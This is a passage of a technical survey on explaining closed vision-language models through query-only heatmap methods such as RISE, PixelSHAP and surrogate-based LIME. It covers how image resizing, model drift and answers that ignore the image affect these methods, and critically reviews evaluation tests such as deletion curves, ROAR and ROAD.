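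RISE averages over many masks, so it doesn't need repeated replies for each mask. The caller can record 1 if the answer appears and 0 if it doesn't, and use every query on a new mask. This works better than repeating masks because it reduces the randomness from the choice of masks as well as the randomness of the replies.

Using ones and zeros in place of probabilities makes the estimates noisier. In the earlier example where 64 regions contribute equally, the ratio of signal to error with 8,000 masks drops from 11 to 1.4. A large effect, such as a region that raises the answer's frequency by 30 percentage points, would still stand out clearly, since the error is only about one point.

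OpenAI's reference also describes a parameter that returns up to 128 replies to one request, though support for parameters varies between models. The billing note mentions only the generated tokens, so repeated replies may cost far less this way than through separate requests. How often each reply appears depends on the temperature the service uses. Using the service's temperature is reasonable for explaining what ordinary users see, but at a temperature of zero the replies would be nearly identical and the caller would again have only label access.

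### Forcing a choice

Replies are harder to count when the same answer can be worded differently, such as "fetch" and "the dog is chasing something its owner threw". A multiple-choice question avoids the problem. OpenAI's interface can force a reply to follow a set format, and according to OpenAI, its Decisions API turns text and images into typed answers, with up to 400 questions per request. It is unclear from the changelog whether the API also returns probabilities.

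However, the options affect which regions matter. Suppose the model must choose between "fetch" and "tug-of-war" for the same photograph of the dog and the ball. With neither object visible, it picks "fetch" half the time. Showing only the dog doesn't change this, because a dog fits both games equally well. The model picks "fetch" 95% of the time with only the ball visible and always with both. The Shapley values are then 0.025 for the dog and 0.475 for the ball, so the dog gets 5% of the credit, compared with 75% in the open question.

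Both results are correct, but the first shows why the model said "fetch" at all, while the second shows why it preferred "fetch" to tug-of-war. A caller who wants to explain a free-form reply therefore can't assume that a multiple-choice version will give the same map.

A model can also answer a forced-choice question correctly without using the image. With four options and a blank image, a model that guesses evenly will be right a quarter of the time, and a model that prefers the first option may be right every time or never, depending on where the correct answer is placed. Shuffling the options averages out the effect of their order. Adding a "cannot tell" option lets the model avoid guessing when the evidence is hidden.

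### Comparing the wording

The other approach lets the model write freely and measures how much its reply changes. The target score is again a cosine similarity between embeddings, as in the GPT-Vision picture of two cars, but here it compares the new reply with the original. This approach needs no answer options and gives a continuous score for every query, but a change in wording can affect the score more than a change in the answer.

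Suppose the original reply is "The dog is playing fetch." When the caller hides a bush, the model writes "It looks like a game of fetch, with the dog running across a lawn." When the caller hides the ball, it writes "The dog is playing tag." If similarity to the original drops from 1 to 0.80 with the bush hidden and to 0.92 with the ball hidden, the heatmap ranks the bush as more important than the ball, although only hiding the ball changed which game the model named.

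The model may give different replies to the same unmasked photograph, so part of any drop in the score may come from this variation rather than the mask. A caller can measure the variation by sending the original image several times. Asking for an answer of one or two words reduces it, but the score can then take fewer values.

A second model can instead judge whether the new reply still implies the original statement, which researchers call entailment. Rezaee and colleagues tested explanations of text prompts with both entailment and cosine similarity, and the choice of measure changed which methods scored well. They scored each method by how much better the model's reply preserved the original statement when the model saw only the selected sentences than when it saw only the rest. On the open model Gemma-2-9B, Gemma's own ranking of the prompt sentences came first of eight methods by entailment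 (0.289) but sixth by cosine similarity (−0.065).

They treat entailment as their gold standard. It does seem better than similarity here, because a paraphrase should pass and a changed fact should fail. But their version drops the judge's "neutral" category, so a reply that omits the original statement still gets a score somewhere between implied and contradicted.

### PixelSHAP on GPT-4o and Gemini

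Unlike the GPT-Vision pictures, *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* includes a quantitative test on commercial models. One program detects the objects in an image and another traces their outlines. PixelSHAP then hides different sets of objects and sends the model the same question each time. The payoff in the Shapley formula is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new reply and the original. For GPT-4o, the embeddings came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

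To save queries, the method first hides each object on its own and then samples some combinations. The first step alone would be ordinary occlusion with object-shaped regions. The paper cites a 92% correlation between this step's results and exact Shapley values, but that figure comes from TokenSHAP, an earlier method for the words of a text prompt, and words may combine differently from objects in a photograph.

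The paper compares three ways to hide an object. Masking its exact outline leaves nearby objects intact but can leave a recognisable silhouette. Masking its bounding box removes the silhouette but may cover parts of other objects. The third, which the paper proposes, masks the box and then restores any other objects inside it.

The test used photographs from COCO, a standard collection with labelled objects. GPT-4o wrote a question about each photograph that required attention to one object, and named that object as the target. Recall@1 is the percentage of images for which PixelSHAP ranked the target first. The last column shows how many points out of 100 similarity fell when the top-ranked object was hidden using the third style.

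| Model | Recall@1, outline | Recall@1, box | Recall@1, box with neighbours restored | Fall in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 67.5 | 25.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 | 21.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.7 | 25.8 |

Always picking the object nearest the centre gave a Recall@1 of 37.5%, and always picking the largest gave 22.7%. PixelSHAP did better than both. The paper reports that PixelSHAP beat the centre baseline by 23 to 30 percentage points across models. That is correct for GPT-4o and Gemini, but the lead was 12 points for LLaVA and 15 for Llama.

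The results show that the method often finds the object the question is about. They are weaker evidence that it finds what the model based its answer on, because the target is the object GPT-4o selected as the one a model should look at. Suppose the question is what a man is holding, and a model guesses "a racket" from the tennis court and the man's pose. A faithful map would highlight the court and the man, but it would count as a miss if the target was the racket. Recall therefore measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

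For the same reason, the scores don't establish the paper's suggestion that more advanced models attend more precisely to the relevant objects. LLaVA's lower recall could mean that it relied on the wrong objects, that PixelSHAP explained it less accurately, or that its wording varied more from reply to reply. GPT-4o wrote the questions, which could have favoured it, but Gemini scored higher.

This test does not compare PixelSHAP with a program that picks the object named in the question without querying the model. Such a program might score well, because a question that requires attention to one object will often name it, as in "What colour is the umbrella?" PixelSHAP would need to beat that program to show that its recall comes from the model's behaviour.

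The fall in similarity does measure behaviour, but the method's lead on this measure is small. Hiding the largest object lowered similarity by 23.7 points, compared with PixelSHAP's 27.6 on GPT-4o and 21.4 on LLaVA. The paper gives a single figure for this baseline without naming the model, so the comparison with LLaVA is loose. Hiding the central object lowered similarity by only 20.9 points, even though the central object was the target more often than the largest one.

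Masking with plain boxes produced the largest falls in similarity on all four models, up to 30.3 on GPT-4o, but the lowest recall on three of them. The paper attributes the larger falls to boxes covering more of the image. If so, hiding a large area can be enough to lower similarity, and the similarity score will tend to favour large objects for reasons unrelated to the question.

PixelSHAP also assigns credit only to the objects it detects, and it leaves the rest of the image visible throughout. It would probably miss the problem with the husky classifier, since detectors don't normally outline snow on the ground. The heatmap would have to divide the credit among the animal and any other detected objects, however little they mattered.

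### How large was the test?

The paper doesn't give the number of images. A later version for driving scenes, *Understanding What Vision-Language Models See in Traffic* (2025), used 250 COCO images and 250 traffic photographs. If the original test also used 250 images, GPT-4o's recall of 60.6% has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. The original paper reports 0.4. An error that small would require about 15,700 images if it included the variation between images, so it probably reflects only the variation between repeated runs on the same images.

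With an error of about three points, PixelSHAP's lead over the central object on GPT-4o is convincing, at more than five standard errors. The seven-point difference between Gemini and GPT-4o is much less certain. The third masking style's three-point advantage over exact outlines on GPT-4o is also much less certain, although that style had the highest recall on all four models.

The later version leaves the origin of the COCO scores unclear. It says human annotators picked an object at random and wrote a question about it. But all 24 of its PixelSHAP recall scores on COCO match the original paper's to two decimal places, and the original paper says GPT-4o wrote the questions. The two accounts can't both be right for the same scores. The number of images is also doubtful, because one of the scores, 57.61%, is impossible for 250 images unless it is an average over at least 27 runs.

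The later version adds results on traffic photographs, where PixelSHAP's Recall@1 was 63.8% for GPT-4o and 64.7% for Gemini, compared with 38.4% for picking the largest object. It also adds a form of RISE that hides random sets of objects, which scored 43.1% and 47.6%, and presents the comparison as confirming the benefit of Shapley values. That may be true, but the comparison would be more convincing with equal numbers of queries. The paper is also inconsistent about how many queries PixelSHAP uses. One passage gives 100 to 300 for scenes with 10 to 15 objects, while another gives two to three per object, which would be 20 to 45.

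Accurate outlines also matter. When the researchers shifted the edges of the object masks by 10% to 30%, performance fell by 8% to 15%. Performance also fell in scenes with more than 15 objects, which are common on busy streets.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

A caller can avoid both repeated sampling and similarity scores by using an open surrogate model. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) query the closed model once and keep its reply. They then hide parts of the prompt and measure how this changes the probabilities that a smaller open model, Qwen-8B, gives to that reply. A LIME-style regression turns the changes into a score for each part of the prompt. They keep only the size of each regression coefficient, so the score doesn't show whether a sentence made the reply more or less likely.

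RoPE-LIME works only on text. Its test used 50 general-knowledge questions, with the five most influential words in each labelled by hand. It scored an AUROC of 0.563. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen labelled word ranks above a randomly chosen unlabelled one, so random guessing would score about 0.5. An earlier method, gSMILE, which queried GPT-4o mini again for every altered prompt, scored 0.431.

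Picov and Goru conclude that good attributions for short questions don't require the closed model. But the labels record which words people consider influential. If GPT-4o mini relies on other words, an accurate explanation of it would score badly here, and Qwen-8B could score better just by responding to the words people expect. The test can't distinguish that possibility from noise in gSMILE.

In a second test, on questions for which people had marked the supporting sentences, RoPE-LIME's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.89, compared with 0.45 to 0.77 for hiding one sentence at a time. These figures are probably too favourable, because Picov and Goru tried combinations of three values for one setting and six for another, then picked the best combination for each group of questions and reported its score on those same questions. In the smallest group, with 24 questions, the best combination scored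 0.815 and the second-best 0.683.

Rezaee and colleagues train their surrogate on the closed model's own replies, which ties it more closely to that model. The surrogate learns to give real pairs of prompts and replies a better score than mismatched ones, and to tell the closed model's replies from those of people or other models. Collecting the training data takes 20,000 queries, and each explanation after that takes none. Their version of LIME needs 1,000 queries per prompt, so the surrogate uses fewer in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain.

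To test faithfulness, they treated two open models as closed and asked them to write biographies from lists of facts. They then removed the facts each method had selected, or kept only those, and used entailment to measure how well a chosen sentence was preserved. On Llama-3.1-8B, the sentence scored 0.620 with only the selected facts and 0.512 without them, a gap of 0.108, compared with 0.131 for LIME. This is a good result for a method that needs no new queries. However, the measure favours methods that select more facts, because keeping every fact would preserve the sentence and removing every fact would usually destroy it.

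For GPT-4o mini, the only commercial model they set out to explain, they asked five language models to rank the same sentences and measured how often their method's top sentence was among each model's top choices. It was among GPT-4o mini's own top choices 64% of the time, and among those of the other four models 70% to 75% of the time. This agreement doesn't show that removing the sentence would have changed what GPT-4o mini wrote.

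An explanation from a surrogate directly describes the surrogate, and may or may not also describe what drove the closed model. RoPE-LIME finds the parts of a prompt that make Qwen-8B more or less likely to produce GPT-4o mini's reply, and the energy-based method finds the sentences that usually go with such replies. Suppose a closed model reads a price from a small tag in an image, but the surrogate can't make out the digits. No region would raise the surrogate's probability of the right price by much, so its map might highlight the product and ignore the tag.

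Surrogates are still useful for deciding what to test. If a surrogate ranks the tag first, the caller can query the closed model 59 times with the tag visible and 59 times with it hidden, and count how often the price changes.

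## Do results from small open models hold for commercial systems?

Researchers have measured most of these methods on image classifiers or on open multimodal models with 13 billion weights or fewer. For those scores to hold on a commercial system, four things would have to be true there as well:

- The method works about as well on one model as on another.
- The model receives the masked image as the caller made it and answers directly from it.
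- The same model answers every query, and it answers the same input in the same way.
- The model relies on the image about as much as the open models did.

### The same method on different models

Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with other methods on four open models, using captions of COCO photographs. In one test, the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls inside the box around the object that a word names. Unlike EAGLE, TAM reads a model's activations and IGOS++ reads its gradients, so neither can run on a closed model. The last column divides EAGLE's insertion score by the highest probability that the word reached as regions came back. (The "7B" in a name means about 7 billion weights.)

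| Model | TAM hits | IGOS++ hits | EAGLE hits | EAGLE insertion | Highest probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18% | 66% | 81% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 53% | 58% | 81% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54% | 67% | 78% | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 58% | 58% | 81% | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

IGOS++ finds objects far better than TAM on LLaVA-1.5, but this result doesn't hold on InternVL3.5, where the two tie at finding objects and TAM gets the higher insertion score, 0.63 against 0.52. Chen and colleagues say that TAM does well only on stronger models because it relies on activation maps. "Stronger" can't mean larger here, since Qwen2.5-VL-3B has fewer than half as many weights as LLaVA-1.5-7B.

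Even TAM's weakness on LLaVA-1.5 depends on the measure. Liang and colleagues measured how well TAM's highlighted area overlaps the object, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. TAM scored 27.7% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, about the same as on Qwen2-VL-7B (28.1%) and better than on InternVL2.5-8B (20.0%). A map that covers most of a dog but is brightest on the grass fails the pointing game, yet still overlaps the dog well. The two groups may also have run TAM with different settings. Some rankings are more stable, though. Liang and colleagues' own method, which also reads activations, beat TAM on all nine models and all three datasets they tried.

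Rankings of query-only methods change between models too. Gu and colleagues used CoPAIR and TRACE to give greedy search a starting point. On CLIP's ResNet-101 version, CoPAIR had the highest insertion score at 0.704, followed by TRACE at 0.685 and greedy search alone at 0.668. On an ordinary ResNet-101 classifier, TRACE was highest at 0.848, followed by greedy search alone at 0.841 and CoPAIR at 0.839. The two networks have similar designs but different training. Gu and colleagues suggest that CoPAIR helps when a model relies more on coarser units of evidence, but nobody could know in advance whether a closed model does.

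Still, query-only methods make no assumption about what is inside the model, which is a good reason to expect them to run and be useful on other models. EAGLE's hit rate barely changes across the four models. Its insertion score rises from 0.64 to 0.86, but that score averages the word's probability, so it is higher for any model that is more confident. The ratio in the last column removes most of that effect and the trend disappears, so the rise is not evidence that stronger models respond to masking more consistently.

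| Method | Models with measured results |
|---|---|
| RISE | Image classifiers such as ResNet50 |
| Estimated gradients | Four image classifiers |
| EAGLE | Four open multimodal models, 3B to 7B |
| PhaseWin, CoPAIR and TRACE | CLIP, ResNet-101, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
| PixelSHAP | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash |

None of these tests includes a leading model of late 2026. The closest substitute is *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026). It includes no heatmaps, but it tests how nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, respond when one region of an image is erased.

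### The image that the model receives

Commercial services often shrink an image before the model processes it. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, Claude models on the standard resolution tier reduce a 1920 × 1080 screenshot to 1456 × 819 pixels, and each visual token covers a patch of 28 × 28 pixels. A mask 50 pixels wide on the original shrinks to about 38. Unless the caller lines the mask up with the patches, it will cover some of them only partly, and those patches will mix the filler with the image next to it. A mask 10 pixels wide shrinks to under 8 pixels, far smaller than a patch. A heatmap drawn at the original resolution can therefore look much more precise than it is.

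Google's *Media resolution* gives an approximate budget of 1,120 tokens per image by default for Gemini 3 and 4, 280 at the low setting and 2,240 at the highest. If the tokens cover the image evenly, each of 64 equal regions gets about 17 tokens at the default setting and about 4 at the low one. A small price tag might therefore be legible at the default setting but not at the low one. A heatmap that doesn't highlight the tag could then be right about the model's answer at low resolution but wrong about its answer at high resolution.

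Default settings also differ between models from the same company. By default, OpenAI keeps a 4,000 × 3,000 pixel photograph at full size for GPT-6 Astra, but its published rules imply that it would shrink the same photograph to roughly 1,830 × 1,370 for GPT-5.4. If a researcher compared heatmaps from the two models without setting the detail level, image size might explain part of the difference. For older models such as GPT-4o, OpenAI first fits the image into a 2,048 × 2,048 pixel square, then shrinks its shorter side to 768 pixels and charges by the 512-pixel tile. If the model also encodes the tiles separately, masking an object that crosses a tile boundary may affect the output differently from masking one inside a tile.

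Cropping an image can enlarge the details a model receives, whereas masking the rest of the image keeps them the same size. At the "high" setting, GPT-6 Astra receives a 2,048 × 2,048 image at 1,600 × 1,600. If the caller sends only a quarter of the image, that crop is small enough not to be resized, so its details are 28% wider and taller than in the full image. The model might then read a label that it couldn't read before. To test whether a region is enough for the original answer, a caller should keep the canvas the same size and cover everything else.

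Resizing is the easiest of these problems to avoid. Anthropic publishes the code that computes the final size, so a caller can resize the image first and draw masks on the result. An optional setting makes the service reject an oversized image instead of shrinking it. OpenAI publishes its resizing rules too, but warns that it may resize images that exceed its limits, even at "original" detail.

### Extra steps before the answer

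A model with tools can look at the image more than once. Gurram and colleagues provided one tool to enlarge a region and another to adjust contrast, and allowed up to three uses per question. Hiding one region can then change where the model zooms. If hiding an arrow stops the model from enlarging the price tag it points to, the heatmap will mark the arrow as important. That correctly describes the whole process, but it doesn't mean the model read the price from the arrow. A zoom tool that works on the original file also recovers detail lost in the service's resizing, so something too small to read at first may decide the answer.

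When a model reasons before answering, its answer also depends on the reasoning text it generates. Masking part of the input can therefore change the answer by changing an early sentence of that text.

Gurram and colleagues tested whether such settings changed how often models reported a lesion (an area of diseased or damaged tissue) that had been erased from the image. They ran three of the commercial models on 150 cases with a cautionary prompt, with solved examples, at the highest reasoning setting, at the highest image resolution, or without tools. The models still reported 36.8% to 66.2% of the erased lesions under every condition, so low resolution and too little reasoning don't fully explain why they fail to respond to a missing region. A heatmap might still rank the regions differently across these conditions.

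Instructions that the user can't see may matter more. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. The models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions common in multimodal evaluations raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. A heatmap made through the developer interface, where the caller may write all the instructions, might therefore not apply to the same model inside a chat product.

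Heavy masking can also keep a model from answering. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 images with uniform grey, all nine commercial models returned a request for a better image, a reply the prompt explicitly allowed. An insertion curve that starts from a grey image would begin with such replies, so its first steep rise might show which regions get the model to answer at all. TRACE has a similar problem because it also hides most of the picture.

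The effect depends on the filler as well as the model. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave open models an explicit "unknown" option. Under heavy noise, Qwen3-32B chose it 81% of the time and Qwen3-4B only 3%. Under heavy black masking, the figures were 5% and 0%. A researcher who tuned a noise-based method on the smaller model would therefore see different behavior on the larger one.

Content filters could also leave gaps. OpenAI blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, so a caller can't make a heatmap for one. For other images, a filter might block some masked versions and not others. If the caller counts a blocked request as a changed answer, the heatmap will mark the hidden region as important because hiding it triggered the filter.

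### Does the same model answer every query?

Heatmap calculations compare one query with another and assume that only the mask differs between them. Random variation in the model's answers is the mildest violation of this assumption. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. At those rates, masking two to five of the 64 regions in an occlusion map would appear to change the answer even if it had no effect. Those models date from 2023, and the rate for a current model could be higher or lower.

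Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always make a model's replies repeatable. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) studied prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. At the lowest temperature, a model always gives the same reply when one token is clearly the most likely, but it picks at random when two are tied. The team tested 131 commercial endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, and easily found prompts with near-ties for most of them. Masking part of an image can also create ties. If hiding the ball leaves "fetch" and "tag" almost tied, the caller may see either answer, so an important region can appear irrelevant in one run and decisive in the next.

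Routing causes larger errors. Chauvin and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's replies for weeks before anyone detected them, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. An occlusion map made from 65 queries at that peak would have included about ten degraded replies. If those replies were correct 60% of the time instead of 90%, about ten regions scattered across the image would each seem 30 points more important than they were. Anthropic also lets a request name several models and offers a test version of server-side fallback, so callers who use these features need to check which model produced each reply.

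Providers sometimes change a model or its instructions without changing its name. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 when the chatbot Grok ran with modified hidden instructions. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in the developer interface, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 may not identify a fixed system, because, as *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out, the provider can alter the configuration around the model and still regard it as the same model.

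*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. If it tracked every endpoint for the whole period, that is about 0.6 changes per endpoint per year, or a 2% chance of a change during a two-week study. A change is even less likely during the minutes or hours it takes to make a single heatmap. However, 34 of the 37 changes affected open-weight models, and the method needs token probabilities, so the rate is weak evidence about the leading closed models.

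A model update in the middle of a run can produce a pattern that looks meaningful. If a caller hides regions from top to bottom, and an update halfway through lowers the answer's probability by 0.1 whatever is hidden, every region in the bottom half looks 0.1 more important than it is. The caller might conclude that the model focuses on the foreground. Hiding regions in random order would scatter the error across the image, and resending the original image at intervals would reveal the drop. Greedy search is harder to protect because each round builds on the regions chosen before the update.

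Chauvin and colleagues' near-tied prompts are also a cheap way to detect changes to a model, because even a tiny change can switch which of the two nearly tied tokens the model outputs. Finding enough of these prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most endpoints. But the method sets the temperature as low as possible, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't let callers set it.

### Answers that don't need the image

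A heatmap is most useful when the model's answer depended on the image, but for many questions in popular tests, the answer mostly doesn't. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models (two from Google and one each from OpenAI and Anthropic) on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the high end.

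These percentages include lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them would keep a third of its accuracy. But guessing can't explain all of the result. Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion weights on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. It beat every leading multimodal model on the held-out questions and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of the answers must have been predictable from the wording of the questions.

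Results vary between models. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) used 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors, all of which required the image, and replaced each image with a blank. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 25%, while that of three other models fell by less than 10%.

You can't tell whether a model used an image from how firmly it holds its answer. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model answered 60 questions from the same exam, with real images and with blank ones. It remarked on the blank image in 35 cases but declined to answer in only 4 to 6. When the questioner then expressed doubt without giving a reason, the model abandoned 62.5% of its answers with real images and 51.8% of those with blanks.

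Removing the whole image shows only whether the model needs some image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) instead swapped each X-ray for another patient's and tested open models on yes-or-no questions about whether a condition was present. When the swap reversed the correct answer, a model that relied on the image should have changed its answer every time, but Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed only 48% to 54% of their correct answers. They also changed 22% to 26% when the correct answer stayed the same. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question.

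Gurram and colleagues' test is the most informative for heatmaps because it changes only one region. They took 219 medical images with a lesion and used a program to replace the lesion with plausible tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact. They computed how much more often a model stopped reporting the lesion after the erasure than after the control edit. This gap is in effect an average occlusion score for the lesion, corrected for the effect of editing. It would be 1 for a model that always stopped reporting the lesion after the erasure and never after the control edit, and 0 for a model whose answers didn't depend on the lesion.

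| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | Still reports an erased lesion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 0.470 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 0.342 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 0.306 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (open) | 75.8% | 42.0% | 0.338 |
| Lingshu-7B (open) | 52.7% | 32.0% | 0.416 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 14.4% | 5.5% | 0.146 |

The commercial models were much more accurate than the open ones when the lesion was present, but they weren't consistently more sensitive to its removal. Qwen3.5-4B had a larger gap than four of the nine commercial models, which counts against the idea that masking works better on stronger models. *Seeing without Looking* gives a similar result for everyday objects. When researchers replaced the object in question with a different one, Qwen3-VL-32B still identified the original object as present 35% of the time, compared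 with 27% for the 4B version. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest rate, at 63%.

Some of the erasures in the medical test were imperfect. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who didn't know which images were edited, still saw a lesion in 16 of a sample of 36. On the 20 erasures they accepted, the nine commercial models reported the lesion 43.3% of the time (confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%), so the problem is real but smaller than the full set suggests. The rate also depended on the wording of the question. The models reported 27% of erased polyps when the question named polyps and 52% when it was about any abnormality. OpenAI warns that its models aren't suitable for interpreting specialised medical images, so we shouldn't assume the same rates for photographs of dogs or streets.

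### What the heatmap means in these cases

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 with the full image and 0.88 with every region hidden, the regions' Shapley values add up to only 0.02. Most software rescales a heatmap before drawing it, so the region with the largest share of that 0.02 can still appear bright red. The map may rank the regions correctly, but nearly all of the 0.90 came from the question or the model's general knowledge. Printing the two probabilities beside the map would show this and would require one extra query.

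The erased lesions are a different case. The commercial models never reported a lesion on a grey image, but often reported one when only the lesion was missing. Something else in the image may have contributed, such as the surrounding tissue or a medical instrument. A heatmap that highlighted the surroundings would look wrong to a doctor, yet it could be faithful. (The grey images don't settle this, because the models asked for a better image instead of answering "no".)

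With text-only access, a heatmap can also miss evidence that the model used. *Seeing without Looking* found that a model's answer can stay the same even when its internal support for that answer has become much weaker. If hiding part of an image weakens the support in this way, the caller sees no change. Reading the reply more closely doesn't help, because the output alone can't show whether a model used an image that was present, as *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out.

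A strong response to masking doesn't prove that a model can tell ordinary images with a lesion from those without one, either. Gurram and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on erased and control images, which raised its gap from 0.338 to 0.758. An occlusion map of the trained model would on average highlight lesions much more strongly. They then tested it on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy video frames, each pair from the same patient, with a polyp in only one frame. The gap on these pairs was 0.243, no better than before the training. Outsiders don't know how much edited or masked material companies use to train commercial models.

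## How can an explanation of a closed model be tested?

Nobody outside the company knows why a closed model gave a particular answer, so there is no known correct heatmap to compare an explanation with. Access to the weights wouldn't provide one either. Every test therefore checks for something that should be true if the heatmap is right but is sometimes also true when it is wrong.

### Removing what the heatmap highlights

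Explanations are usually tested with insertion and deletion scores. These tests add or remove parts of the input in ranked order and plot how the model's score for its answer changes, so their standard form requires access to that score. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) divides the ranked parts into at most 20 groups, so each curve takes up to 21 runs of the model. A caller who can see only the model's text can instead count how often the answer changes. With 20 replies per step, each curve then takes up to 420 queries.

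The main weakness is that partly erased pictures look unlike anything in the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so the damaged pictures still held most of the information, and most of the original fall happened because they were unfamiliar to the classifier.

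A deletion curve mixes the two effects, so a heatmap can score well just because removing the pixels it ranks highest makes the picture look stranger. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) report that removal scores sometimes rate completely random maps above maps that match a known correct explanation. Looking only at the start of the curve, where the picture is still mostly intact, partly addresses this problem. Liang and colleagues report the change after removing the top 10%, 20% and 30% of pixels.

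With multimodal models, the curve may also barely fall. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped only marginally even when up to 75% of the visual evidence was covered. A deletion score would then rate every heatmap as poor, including a correct one. One reason, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also gives, is that the model may not need the input. *Seeing without Looking* adds that the picture may contain the same evidence twice, or that coarse visual cues may be enough. Hiding every region at once can test for the first reason but can't distinguish between the other two.

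Insertion results also depend on the starting image. *DEX-AR* (2026) starts from a heavily blurred image that keeps only the global structure. A model might recognise a beach from that blur, and then no region would get credit for the word "beach".

Finally, some methods, including greedy search and PhaseWin, optimise nearly the same score that is later used to grade them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a method trained directly on insertion and deletion. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a similar point about Value Zeroing, which zeroes out features and records the effect. In theory, no method should beat it on a test that measures the same effect. This overlap isn't a problem if the user only wants to know which regions change the answer when they are greyed out. If the claim is broader, the test should at least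 use a different filler from the one used to make the map.

### Retraining, and corrections that avoid it

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) so that the altered images would no longer differ from the network's training data. ROAR makes a heatmap for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the result. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels probably carried information that the remaining ones didn't. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network) did no better than a random ranking. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy gradient maps, clearly beat the random ranking.

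Outsiders can't run ROAR on a closed model because they don't have the training data and can't retrain the model. ROAR also tests the explanation on a retrained network rather than the one it describes.

Because ROAR retrains the model after removing features, it measures which features a new model would need, whereas a user of a closed model wants to know which ones the existing model used. Hooker and colleagues' own toy example shows why this difference matters. It has 16 features, of which four carry information about the label, and all of them may share a common source of noise. They tried the worst possible ranking, which removes the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they count as a failure of the test. With retraining, it didn't fall until they started removing the four informative features. But a sensible model would use the twelve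 features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Removing them disrupts that model, so the early fall in accuracy partly reflects what it relied on.

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the pattern of removed pixels. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on the black-and-white masks alone, without pixel values from the photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy on a ten-class dataset, compared with 85% for full images. A closed model hasn't trained on such masks, but it may still recognise a dog from the shape of a greyed-out area.

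Rong and colleagues' correction, ROAD (remove and debias), changes only the filler. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, plus a little noise. This makes the removed pixels much harder to spot. Without retraining, the fixed-colour filler gave unrelated rankings of eight explanation methods when the most important pixels were removed first and when the least important were (a correlation of 0.01). The new filler raised that correlation to 0.58. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, so Rong and colleagues concluded that retraining was no longer necessary.

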